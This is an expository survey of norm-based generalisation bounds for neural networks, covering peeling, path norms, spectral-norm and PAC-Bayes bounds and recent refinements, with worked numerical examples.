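Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, set out rules for such calculations. Their definition takes the absolute value of the signed sum, |Σ sᵢf(xᵢ)|, so a function and its negative count equally. Adding all weighted averages of a class's functions and their negatives leaves the complexity unchanged, because for any given signs the sum for a weighted average is the weighted average of the functions' sums, which can't exceed the largest of them. Multiplying every function by A multiplies the complexity by A. Applying a function σ with σ(0)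 = 0 and Lipschitz constant s to every function in the class multiplies the complexity by at most 2s. This last rule, the contraction principle, is due to Michel Ledoux and Talagrand.

A unit whose incoming weights have l1 norm at most A takes a weighted average of the outputs below it and their negatives, multiplies it by at most A, and applies σ. Each layer therefore multiplies the complexity by at most 2sA, however many units it has. The n input coordinates have a complexity of order B√((ln n)/m), and the margin enters only once, at the end, through the ramp of slope 1/γ. For L layers, the complexity term is of order

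(2sA)^L · (B/γ) · √((ln n)/m).

Koltchinskii and Panchenko had already reached this rate in their 2002 journal article *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*. They used normally distributed random numbers instead of random signs, and their factor of 2 comes from Slepian's comparison lemma. The exact factor is the product of 2sA over the layers if connections run only between neighbouring layers, and the product of 2sA + 1 if connections may skip layers. For odd activations, those with σ(−z) = −σ(z), the 2 disappears in both cases. Like Bartlett's theorem, their result does not cover the ReLU.

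Bartlett's term was of order (cA)^(L(L+1)/2)/γ^L, and in Anthony and Bartlett's version c is also 2s, so the two can be compared directly. With cA = 2 and five layers, the factor falls from 32,768 to 32. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 0.1, the number of examples needed falls from 740 billion to about 700,000, again ignoring constants. Halving the margin now multiplies that number by 4 at any depth, compared with 1,024 for five layers under Bartlett's bound.

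For two-layer networks, Bartlett and Mendelson give a bound of order sA²B√((ln n)/m) when both the output weights and each hidden unit's incoming weights have l1 norm at most A. Bartlett's earlier bound grew as A³, so doubling A multiplies the required number of examples by 16 under the newer bound, compared with 64 under the earlier one.

They also show that one can estimate a class's Rademacher complexity from a single training set and a single draw of signs. This is hard for neural networks because it requires finding the weights that best fit random labels. Building the complexity up layer by layer avoids that search.

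### Peeling a ReLU network

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) extended the argument to ReLU networks and other norms. Its method, known as peeling, removes a network's layers one at a time, starting from the output. The clearest case uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose layer j's weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ and the inputs have l2 norm at most B. Let g(x) be the list of h numbers that the last hidden layer outputs.

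1. Remove the top layer. The network's output is linear in the top weights. As with linear predictors, the complexity is therefore M_L times the average of the largest possible length of the vector (1/m) Σ sᵢg(xᵢ).
2. Reduce the layer below to one unit. This vector has one coordinate for each hidden unit. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights doubles its output, so each coordinate equals the l2 norm of that unit's weights times the score the unit would get with weights of norm 1. The squared norms of the units add up to at most (M_{L−1})², and the squared length of the vector is the sum of the squared norms times the squared scores. That sum is largest when the unit with the best score has all the norm and the other h − 1 units have none.
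3. Remove the activation. What remains is the complexity of a single ReLU unit with weights of norm 1, multiplied by M_{L−1}. By the contraction principle, dropping the ReLU costs a factor of 2.
4. Repeat. The remaining unit is now a linear function of the layer below it, as in step 1 but with one layer fewer. At the end only a linear function of the inputs is left, with complexity at most B/√m.

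Collecting the factors gives

complexity ≤ 2^(L−1) · M₁M₂…M_L · B/√m.

Golowich and colleagues quote the bound with 2^L instead of 2^(L−1). The width h drops out in step 2, so the bound holds even for infinitely wide layers.

If B = 1, m = 10,000 and every layer has Frobenius norm 1, the bound is 0.02 for two layers, 0.16 for five and 5.12 for ten. With these norms no output can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the margin can't exceed 1 either, and the bound on the error rate is vacuous for ten layers.

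The bound is independent of width only if the norms stay the same as the network gets wider, and they may not. For example, a layer that passes h inputs through unchanged needs h weights equal to 1, so its Frobenius norm is √h, or about 32 for 1,000 units.

### Where the factor of 2 comes from

Talagrand's lemma, which turned margins into error rates for linear classifiers, has no factor of 2 because it applies to complexity without the absolute value. Peeling needs the absolute value because the layer above can multiply a unit's output by a negative weight. For an odd activation, the absolute value makes no difference, since negating a unit's incoming weights negates its output and the class therefore contains the negative of every function. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its class lacks those negatives.

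Neyshabur and his co-authors show with a small example that a ReLU layer can add complexity. Two functions have the values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three training inputs. Over all choices of signs s₁, s₂, s₃ = ±1, the larger of |s₁ + s₃| and |s₂ + s₃| averages 1.5. A ReLU unit that gives these functions weights of 0.5 and −0.5, which have l1 norm 1, receives (0.5, −0.5, 0) and outputs (0.5, 0, 0). Both original sums are zero for a quarter of the sign choices, and there the new function's signed sum has absolute value 0.5. Including the new function therefore raises the average to 1.625. A proof that removes one layer at a time has to allow for some growth at each layer, and the factor of 2 per layer makes the bound exponential in depth. Golowich and colleagues later found a way to stop these factors from multiplying.

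### The condition on p and q

Neyshabur and colleagues treat the Frobenius norm and Bartlett's l1 limit as members of one family. They compute the lp norm of the incoming weights of each unit in a layer, (Σ|w|^p)^(1/p), and then the lq norm of the resulting list, which has one number per unit. If q = ∞, the lq norm is the largest number in the list, so the limit applies to each unit separately. If q = p, it is the lp norm of all the weights in the layer.

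For example, suppose a layer has two units with incoming weights (3, −4) and (6, 8). Their l2 norms are 5 and 10, and their l1 norms are 7 and 14. With p = q = 2, the norm of the layer is √125, or about 11.2, which is its Frobenius norm. With p = 2 and q = ∞ it is 10. With p = 1 and q = ∞ it is 14, the quantity that Bartlett limits by A. With p = q = 1 it is 21.

The peeling steps stay the same, but the best choice in step 2 may change. The largest inner product between a given vector and weights of lp norm 1 is the vector's lp* norm, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. This is the l2 norm for p = 2 and the largest entry in absolute value for p = 1. Step 2 therefore has to divide a fixed lq norm among h units so that the lp* norm of the result is as large as possible. Giving everything to one unit is still best if q is at most p*, but spreading it evenly is better if q is greater than p*. Each of h equally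 good units then gets a norm of h^(−1/q), and together they achieve h^(1/p* − 1/q), a gain over one unit that grows with the width.

The complexity bound is therefore the product of the layer norms, times the complexity of a linear predictor, times a factor of

2 · h^(1 − 1/p − 1/q)

for each hidden layer. The exponent of h counts as zero when it would be negative. Width disappears when 1/p + 1/q is at least 1.

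| Limit on the weights | p | q | 1/p + 1/q | Width factor per hidden layer | Factor for h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all absolute values in a layer | 1 | 1 | 2 | none | 1 |
| l1 norm of each unit (Bartlett) | 1 | ∞ | 1 | none | 1 |
| Frobenius norm (weight decay) | 2 | 2 | 1 | none | 1 |
| l3 norm of all weights in a layer | 3 | 3 | 2/3 | h^(1/3) | 10 |
| l2 norm of each unit | 2 | ∞ | 1/2 | √h | 32 |

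Weight decay and Bartlett's limit are both exactly at the threshold. For Bartlett's limit, the formula reproduces the growth of order (2A)^L that Koltchinskii and Panchenko found and extends it to ReLU units. When an lp norm limits all the weights of a layer together, width drops out of the bound only if p is at most 2. For p above 2, the linear part of the bound also shrinks more slowly with the number of examples m, as m^(−1/p) instead of m^(−1/2).

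A bound that does not depend on width can still be loose. Limiting the sum of all absolute weights in a layer is much stricter than limiting the largest l1 norm of any one unit, yet the formula for the bound is the same in both cases. Neyshabur and his co-authors expected that a better analysis would give different bounds for the two.

### Copying units to shrink the norm

To show that the factor of √h in the upper bound is not an artefact of the proof, Neyshabur and his co-authors build networks that can give a set of points any labels even as the networks' norms become arbitrarily small.

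A two-layer network f can label the corners of an n-dimensional cube in any way, with a margin of 1, using one hidden unit per corner. Each unit's weights match the signs of its corner's coordinates, and subtracting n − 1 from the weighted sum makes the unit output 1 at that corner and 0 at all the others. The output weights, each +1 or −1, set the labels.

We now add a layer by replacing the output unit with h hidden units. A ReLU passes on only positive values, so half of these units compute f and half compute −f. A new output unit gives weight 2/h to each copy of f and −2/h to each copy of −f. The network still computes f, so the labels and margins do not change.

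If the limit applies to each unit's l2 norm, adding copies doesn't raise the layer's norm, because each copy has the same norm as the unit it replaced. The new output unit has h weights of size 2/h, so their l2 norm is 2/√h. With a million copies, the product of the layer norms is 500 times smaller than it was. Since h can be arbitrarily large, networks with an arbitrarily small product can produce every labelling of the cube's corners, so the limit gives no guarantee.

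The same calculation gives the threshold. For general p and q, making h copies multiplies the norm of their layer by h^(1/q), and the averaging weights have lp norm 2h^(1/p − 1). The product of the norms therefore changes by a factor of 2h^(1/p + 1/q − 1), which shrinks with h exactly when 1/p + 1/q is below 1. With the Frobenius norm (p = q = 2), the powers of h cancel, so the product does not shrink as h grows.

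According to the paper, limiting each unit's l2 norm removes width from the bound for two layers but not for deeper networks. For two layers, the paper relies on work by Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul, in which the hidden layer is fixed and contains every possible unit with weights of norm 1, so the learner chooses only the output weights. In an ordinary two-layer ReLU network the learner also chooses the hidden units, and the limit fails there too. Replacing each hidden unit with N copies and dividing its output weight by N preserves the function and the hidden units' norms, but reduces the l2 norm of the output weights by a factor of √N.

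*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer removes the dependence on width, but limiting its spectral norm does not. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It is never smaller than the l2 norm of any single unit's weights, so limiting it is stricter than limiting each unit's l2 norm. For deep networks, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound without width that uses the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, but the bound depends exponentially on these norms.

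The cube construction also gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed when width drops out. With Frobenius norms, it shatters m points using a product of norms of about m, up to logarithmic factors. Learning with a product of P can therefore require about P examples, while the upper bound is about P². This leaves a gap between linear and quadratic dependence on the product of norms.

### Products, sums and the rescaling of ReLU units

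The bounds contain the product of the layer norms, but weight decay penalises a sum. For ReLU networks, the two kinds of limit describe the same functions. If c is positive, σ(cz) = cσ(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. The same rescaling works for a whole layer at once.

A two-layer network whose layers have Frobenius norms 100 and 0.01 has a norm product of 1, but its sum of squared norms is about 10,000. Dividing the first layer by 100 and multiplying the second by 100 makes both norms 1. The product is still 1, but the sum of squares falls to 2, the smallest value possible for this product, because positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal.

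If the squared weights of an L-layer network add up to S, the product of its Frobenius norms is at most (S/L)^(L/2), and the network reaches this value when all its layers have the same norm. A limit on the product and the corresponding limit on the sum therefore allow ReLU networks to compute exactly the same functions, which is why the bound covers weight decay. For other activations, a small sum still implies a small product, but the converse fails because rescaling the layers would change the function. The bound also becomes more sensitive to S as depth increases, since doubling S multiplies the largest possible product by 5.7 for five layers and by 32 for ten.

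Neyshabur and his co-authors report, from informal experience, that optimisation still proceeds rather differently with a limit on the product than with a limit on the sum.

Rescaling also links weight decay to the l1 norm in a two-layer ReLU network. A hidden unit with incoming weights of l2 norm a and a single outgoing weight u contributes a² + u² to the sum of squares. This is at least 2a|u|, and rescaling the unit can bring it down to exactly that, so the smallest possible sum of squares is twice the l1 norm of the output weights, measured after rescaling every hidden unit to a = 1. For the output layer of such a network, weight decay is therefore equivalent to the l1 limit in Bartlett's theorem.

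### The path norm

When a norm limit applies to each unit separately, the same function can have very different norms depending on how its weights are scaled. For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden units, one with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 5, and the other with incoming weights 30 and 10 and outgoing weight 0.1. The largest l1 norm in the hidden layer is 40 and the output weights have l1 norm 5.1, so the product is 204. If both hidden units are rescaled so that their incoming weights have l1 norm 1, the outgoing weights become 15 and 4, and the product falls to 19, although the function hasn't changed.

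The path norm is 19 for both versions. To compute it, we multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output and take the lp norm of the products. The four paths in the example have products 5, 10, 3 and 1, so the norm with p = 1 is their sum, 19. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and divides the next by c, so no path product changes.

Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for layered ReLU networks, the smallest path norm with which a network of a given shape can compute a function equals the smallest product of per-unit norms. As in the example, they rescale each hidden unit, starting from the bottom layer, until its incoming weights have lp norm 1. The sum over paths then simplifies one layer at a time, leaving only the lp norm of the output weights. This is also the product of the per-unit norms, because all the others are 1.

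A network with 1,000 inputs and four hidden layers of 1,000 units each has 10^15 paths, but we don't need to list them to compute the path norm. For p = 1, we can replace every weight with its absolute value, set every input to 1 and read off the output.

With p = 1, a path norm of at most φ gives a complexity bound of 2^L · φB√(ln(2n)/m), where B now limits the largest coordinate of an input. The bound also holds for networks whose connections skip layers. With p = 2, the path norm still doesn't change under rescaling, but it fails to remove width, as does a limit on each unit's l2 norm. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, list a capacity for it that is multiplied by the number of units in each layer, and they call this dependence unavoidable.

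The original path-norm results don't cover some common parts of modern networks. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the path norm and its bounds to ReLU networks with constants, skip connections and max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values. In a layered network, this path norm is also sharper than the product of the layers' operator norms, a family that includes the spectral norm. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses a related distance between two sets of weights to bound how much a network's output can change when its weights change. Such bounds help when engineers delete weights or store them with fewer digits.

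Per-unit limits and the path norm also don't distinguish between units that share a lower unit's output and units that each have their own copy of it. If three units in one layer use the output of the same unit below, giving each its own copy changes neither the function, nor any unit's norm, nor the path norm. Neyshabur and his co-authors prove that, under these limits, any function such a network can compute can also be computed by a tree-shaped network with the same norm, in which every hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They regard this as a weakness, because people usually expect the lower layers of a deep network to learn features that many later units can use. The extra copies do increase the Frobenius norm, so weight decay somewhat favours sharing units over copying them.

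## What do spectral norms and margins add?

The peeling bound multiplies the Frobenius norms of the layers, so ten layers that pass 1,000 inputs through unchanged raise it by a factor of 10^15. Each of these layers has a spectral norm of 1, because it stretches no vector, and the product of all ten is still 1. In 2017 two groups proved bounds that multiply only the layers' spectral norms and add up the other norms.

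### Spectral norms and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If two inputs are a distance t apart, multiplying them by the first weight matrix leaves them at most s₁t apart, where s₁ is the matrix's spectral norm. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the distance is still at most s₁t after the first layer. Each later layer multiplies the distance by at most its own spectral norm, so the outputs of an L-layer network are at most s₁s₂…s_L·t apart. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant can be much lower, because a layer may stretch most in a direction that the layers below it never produce.

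When the outputs change, the difference between any two of them changes by at most twice as much. An input with margin γ therefore has to move by at least γ/(2s₁s₂…s_L) before its label can change. This is a lower bound on the input's distance to the decision boundary, which for a linear classifier is the ratio of margin to norm.

### The spectral complexity bound

The theorem in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) also uses a second norm, the (2,1) norm. A layer's (2,1) norm is the sum of the l2 norms of its units' incoming weight vectors. For two units with incoming weights (3, −4) and (6, 8), it is 5 + 10 = 15.

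Before seeing the data, choose a reference matrix Zⱼ for each layer, which may simply be zero. Let sⱼ be the spectral norm of Wⱼ, and let bⱼ be the (2,1) norm of the difference Wⱼ − Zⱼ. The spectral complexity of the network is

R = s₁s₂…s_L · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network of the given shape and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + a term of order BR ln(h)/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/m),

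ignoring logarithms of m and some smaller terms. Here h is the size of the largest layer, counting the input as a layer. For other activations, their Lipschitz constants join the product.

For a linear predictor with one output and a zero reference matrix, R is the l2 norm of the weights, and the theorem recovers the linear bound MB/(γ√m) up to logarithms. The number of classes does not appear separately, whereas earlier analyses included a factor of its square root. Depth appears only through the product and the sum, though the sum contributes a factor of L^(3/2) when all layers are alike.

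The reference matrices are useful when one can guess roughly what a layer will do. In a residual network, each layer adds something to its input, so Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix as the reference. The correction then measures only how far the layer is from passing its input through unchanged. The spectral norms still measure the whole matrix, whatever the reference.

### A three-layer example

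Consider a ReLU network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, and set every reference matrix to zero.

| Layer | Weights | Spectral norm sⱼ | Frobenius norm | (2,1) norm bⱼ | (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity matrix | 1 | 10 | 100 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 100 identical units, each with weights of l2 norm 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 3 | One unit with weights of l2 norm 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

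The product of the spectral norms is 6. The last column sums to 27.2, and 27.2^(3/2) ≈ 142, so R is about 6 · 142 ≈ 850. With B = 1, γ = 1 and m = 10,000, BR/(γ√m) is 8.5, so the bound is vacuous. The older peeling bound is smaller here, with 2² · 10 · 2 · 3 = 240 in place of 850.

If the reference matrix for the first layer is the identity, that layer's correction disappears, and R falls to about 80 and the term to 0.8.

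Inserting ten more identity layers after the first leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the peeling bound from 240 to about 2.5 × 10^15. R rises to about 23,000 with zero reference matrices, but stays at 80 with identity reference matrices.

These figures leave out the constants. When the norm limits are fixed in advance, the theorem multiplies BR/(γ√m) by 72 ln(2h) ln m, which is about 3,500 in this example. Even with R = 80, m would have to reach about 700 billion before the term fell below 1.

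### Covering one layer, then the whole network

The proof counts how many networks are distinguishable on the training inputs, up to a small error, starting with a single layer. Let X be the table of the layer's inputs, with one row per training example, and let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a layer with n inputs and h units, consider the 2nh layers in which one unit copies one input coordinate, with a plus or minus sign and a fixed scale, and every other weight is zero. The output of any layer with a limited (2,1) norm is a weighted average of the outputs of these simple layers.

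Maurey's sampling lemma, which Bartlett used to shorten a wide layer to a few units, can therefore replace the full weight matrix by a short list of single weights. If the (2,1) norm is at most b, then k simple layers are enough to come within b‖X‖/√k of the true output. An error of ε therefore needs k = b²‖X‖²/ε², and the number of possible lists is at most (2nh)^k. Its logarithm is

(b²‖X‖²/ε²) · ln(2nh),

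so the width appears only inside a logarithm. The (2,1) norm comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each unit and adding the results over the units. Using the Frobenius norm in this step would bring in an extra factor of the dimension.

Next, the proof carries the approximation through the layers. For every approximate output of the first layer, it builds a list of approximate outputs for the second layer, and so on, so the sizes of the lists multiply. An error that enters at layer j grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. The data reaching layer j have also grown by at most the spectral norms of the earlier layers. If layer j may contribute a fraction αⱼ of the final error ε, the logarithm of its list is therefore proportional to

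(s₁s₂…s_L)² · (bⱼ/sⱼ)² / αⱼ².

The fractions αⱼ must add up to 1, and the sum over layers is smallest when αⱼ is proportional to (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3). The sum then equals [Σ(bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3)]³, whose square root is the correction in R. Older covering proofs approximated every weight separately, so their bounds included the number of weights as a factor. This proof only has to approximate the layers' outputs on the training inputs.

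The last step converts the count into a bound on the error rate. A standard formula, Dudley's entropy integral, adds up the square roots of these logarithms over all scales ε and gives a Rademacher complexity of order R‖X‖/m, up to logarithmic factors. The ramp function introduces a factor of 1/γ. Finally, the proof splits δ over a grid of possible norms and margins, as Anthony and Bartlett did for γ, so that the bound holds for norms measured after training.

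Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound. The Rademacher complexity of networks with a given product of spectral norms grows at least in proportion to that product, so any bound proved using this class must include it. The lower bound does not include the correction term, so it does not show which correction is needed. Some correction is necessary, because the 2022 work on one-hidden-layer networks showed that limiting the spectral norm alone does not remove the dependence on width.

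### Margins in a trained AlexNet

The experiments in the same paper test whether the quantities in the theorem rise and fall with the difficulty of the task, rather than using the theorem to predict an error rate, because its constants are so large. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, after removing all its normalisation and regularisation. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps, each computed from a few examples, with a constant step size. The data were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories). They also trained on copies of the first two with random labels, which a network can memorise but not learn from.

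On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms tracked the generalisation gap during training much more closely than the l2 norm of the weights did, for both true and random labels. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The graph rescales the norm-based quantities and the gap to fit on one scale, so it shows that the curves have similar shapes but not that the bound has the right size.

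They divided each training example's margin by R‖X‖/m, the normalisation from the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the margins for true and random labels looked similar before normalisation, but afterwards those for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST, the easiest dataset, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. The distributions of normalised margins also stabilised during training, even though the weights kept growing.

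By this measure, CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The paper describes this as consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. But unlike random labels, CIFAR-100's labels contain something to learn, so the measure may not distinguish very well between a hard task and an impossible one.

Weight decay did not visibly increase the normalised margins at any strength tested. Bartlett argued in 1996 that his theorem supported weight decay, but this experiment adds no evidence for that argument. It does not show that weight decay is useless, since the paper also reports that regularisation slightly improves test error.

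The plotted results use an earlier version of R, with the sum of the absolute values of a layer's weights instead of the (2,1) norm. Replacing that sum with the (2,1) or Frobenius norm made a negligible difference. This suggests that the spectral norms and margins, rather than the correction term, produced most of the pattern.

In a further test, adding random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins changed the predicted label in 5.86% of cases, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins. The theorem doesn't explain why SGD finds networks with large margins, a question the paper leaves open.

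### The PAC-Bayes version

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to randomly perturbed networks. It compares a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data, with a posterior, which is a second distribution centred on the trained weights. The generalisation gap is at most of order √(KL/m), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior.

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Their main lemma limits the damage. If the noise in each layer has a spectral norm uⱼ of at most sⱼ/L, the output moves by at most

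eB · s₁s₂…s_L · (u₁/s₁ + … + u_L/s_L).

The factor e (about 2.718) appears because the noise can raise each layer's spectral norm by a factor of 1 + 1/L, and the product of L such factors is less than e. If three layers each have spectral norm 2, the noise in each has spectral norm 0.1, and B = 1, the output changes by at most 3.3.

If the noise moves no output by more than γ/4, then no margin changes by more than γ/2, and a guarantee for the cloud also covers the trained network itself. When the prior and posterior have the same σ and the prior is centred on zero, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². The proof therefore makes σ as large as the margin allows, so networks that tolerate more noise get better bounds. Writing Fⱼ for the Frobenius norm of layer j, the resulting term is of order

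(B/(γ√m)) · s₁s₂…s_L · L√(h ln(Lh)) · √(F₁²/s₁² + … + F_L²/s_L²).

The product of spectral norms is the same as before, but the correction now contains the width h. Since a layer's (2,1) norm is at most √h times its Frobenius norm, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is never worse, apart from logarithms, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-layer example with zero references, the PAC-Bayes expression is about 1,800 before counting its logarithm, while R is 850. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes bound is its much shorter proof, which one can adapt by changing the prior or the noise.

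Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their bound with one based on the VC dimension. Even if B, γ and the spectral norms are as favourable as possible and the layers are alike, their bound is smaller only if each layer's Frobenius norm Fⱼ is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm sⱼ. For five layers of 1,000 units, √(h/L) is about 14. A random matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1/√1000 has a Frobenius norm of about 32 and a spectral norm of about 2, a ratio of 16, so it does not meet this condition. The weights need some structure, for example many units that resemble each other or have weights close to zero.

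### Distance from the starting weights

Training normally starts from random weights, and in a wide network much of the random matrix may survive training. Norms measured from zero include all of this surviving part. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, demonstrate the problem with an untrained network. Because the network has not seen the data, its generalisation gap is of order 1/√m whatever its width. Yet under a standard random initialisation, the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows at least as fast as h^(L−2), up to logarithms. For five layers, making the network ten times wider multiplies this measure by about 1,000, although the gap does not change.

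The starting weights do not depend on the training data, so a bound can use them as its reference point. A PAC-Bayes bound can centre its prior on the starting weights instead of on zero, and the KL divergence then contains the squared distance the weights have moved. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy did this in 2017. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, each Zⱼ can be set to the starting matrix of its layer.

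This helps only if training moves the weights a short distance. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the distance mostly stayed constant or fell as the networks became wider, with at most a slight rise at very large widths. The training objective did not penalise distance, so this is a case of implicit regularisation. The distance grew with the fraction of random labels, as one would expect of a measure of how much a network has to memorise, and also with the number of training examples.

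In the PAC-Bayes bound, measuring distance from initialisation instead of from zero saves a factor of √h, but another √h remains because of the noise. For networks whose units are all linear, Nagarajan and Kolter bound the Rademacher complexity in terms of the distance r, with no dependence on width apart from logarithms. The bound grows as (r + 1)^L, times another factor exponential in L. They could not extend it to ReLU networks. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), still lists as open why training keeps the distance small and whether a small distance is enough to explain generalisation.

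### Refinements in 2025 and 2026

For two-layer networks, Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the distance from the start with the path norm. With one output, their measure is the sum over hidden units of

|output weight| × (l2 distance that the unit's incoming weights have moved).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this quantity is at most the Frobenius norm of the output weights times the Frobenius distance moved by the hidden layer. It can be much smaller: if all h output weights have size 1/√h and only one hidden unit has moved, it is smaller by a factor of √h. The bound also has a term for the hidden units' initial outputs, and it depends logarithmically on the width. The usual path-norm argument rescales ReLU units, which does not work when distances are measured from a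 non-zero starting point. Lei and Xie instead group the units into bands by how far they have moved, with each band covering twice the range of the previous one, and bound each band separately. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to a logarithm for networks with bounded Frobenius norms.

They then computed their bound and several earlier ones, with all constants included, on two binary tasks: telling 1 from 7 in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 270 million weights, and was trained on 13,007 examples. Only the new bound stayed below 1 in every setting; the others included the spectral bound and the PAC-Bayes bound of 2017. This is progress, given that the constants of the spectral bound make it vacuous even in small examples. But a bound below 1 is a weak guarantee on a binary task, where guessing gets about half the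 answers right, and the result covers only one hidden layer.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) bounds the Rademacher complexity of deep ReLU networks whose weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values. The bound does not depend explicitly on depth, whereas earlier bounds of this kind usually grew exponentially with it.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the noise in the PAC-Bayes proof differently from Neyshabur and colleagues, who added the same amount to every weight. A network may tolerate a large change in one weight and only a small one in another. The new framework therefore uses a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly each direction in the weights affects the output, and a formula gives the best noise for that matrix. Different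 matrices lead to bounds for plain, residual and convolutional networks.

The gains depend on the choice of matrix. The simplest choice treats all directions within a layer alike. It changes the factor h ln(Lh) under the square root to h², so the bound is worse than the 2017 bound for wide networks. If only K directions per layer matter, where K is the number of classes, the factor becomes K. For 1,000 units, five layers and ten classes, that would make the bound about 29 times smaller. This smaller bound holds only for networks with that structure, and the h² version applies to the rest. The main text has no experiments, and the bound for plain networks keeps the product of spectral norms.

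Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace that product with a sum over layers. Each layer contributes (its number of inputs + its number of units) × the effective dimension of its inputs, which is an estimate of how many directions those inputs meaningfully vary in across the training examples. The gap is of the order of √(sum/m), up to logarithms. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, but if its inputs vary in only ten directions, it contributes 20,000 to the sum.

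Li and Xu prove that this can improve exponentially on bounds that use spectral norms. In their experiments, the measure fell as networks grew, and most layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero. But their unconditional theorem also depends on how the layers respond to the unknown distribution of new examples. The version that uses only the training data needs an extra condition, and how to verify that condition remains an open question.

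## Can depth drop out of the bound as well?

Peeling removed width from the bound but left a factor of 2 for every layer. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether a bound for ReLU networks could depend on the product of the layers' norms without this factor.

Golowich and colleagues describe a case in which depth clearly should not matter. A single ReLU unit σ(w·x) with ‖w‖ at most M has a complexity of at most MB/√m, like a linear predictor. Now pass its output through a chain of further ReLU units, each with one incoming weight:

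f(x) = σ(w_L · σ( … σ(w₂ · σ(w₁·x)) … )),

where w₁ is a vector and w₂ to w_L are single numbers. If these numbers are all positive, every unit after the first only rescales a value that is already non-negative. The chain then computes σ(w·x), with w equal to w₁ times the product of the other weights. If one of the numbers is negative, the output is zero everywhere. So chains of any depth with ‖w₁‖·|w₂|…|w_L| ≤ M compute exactly the same functions as one ReLU unit with norm at most M, and learning them takes the same number of examples.

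A good bound for this class should therefore be about MB/√m at any depth L. For ten layers, the peeling bound in the form Golowich and colleagues quote is 2^10 = 1,024 times too large.

### Peeling inside a logarithm

Golowich and colleagues keep the peeling argument but apply it to a different quantity. Let S be the largest value of Σ sᵢf(xᵢ) over the class, so that the complexity is the average of S divided by m. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

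average of S ≤ (1/λ) ln(average of e^(λS)).

The peeling now takes place on the right-hand side. Removing a layer still introduces a factor of 2, because e^|z| is at most e^z + e^(−z) and, with random signs, both terms have the same average. But this factor is now inside the logarithm, so the 2^L from L layers contributes only L ln 2.

Let Fⱼ be the Frobenius norm of layer j and P the product F₁F₂…F_L. Once all the layers are gone, only the length of Σ sᵢxᵢ remains, and the bound is

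m × complexity ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + PB√m + λP²B²m/2.

The middle term is the familiar one for linear predictors. The last term allows for fluctuations in the length of Σ sᵢxᵢ, which stay small because flipping one sign changes that length by at most 2B. A small λ makes the first term large and a large λ makes the last term large. The best choice balances them and gives

complexity ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · F₁F₂…F_L · B/√m.

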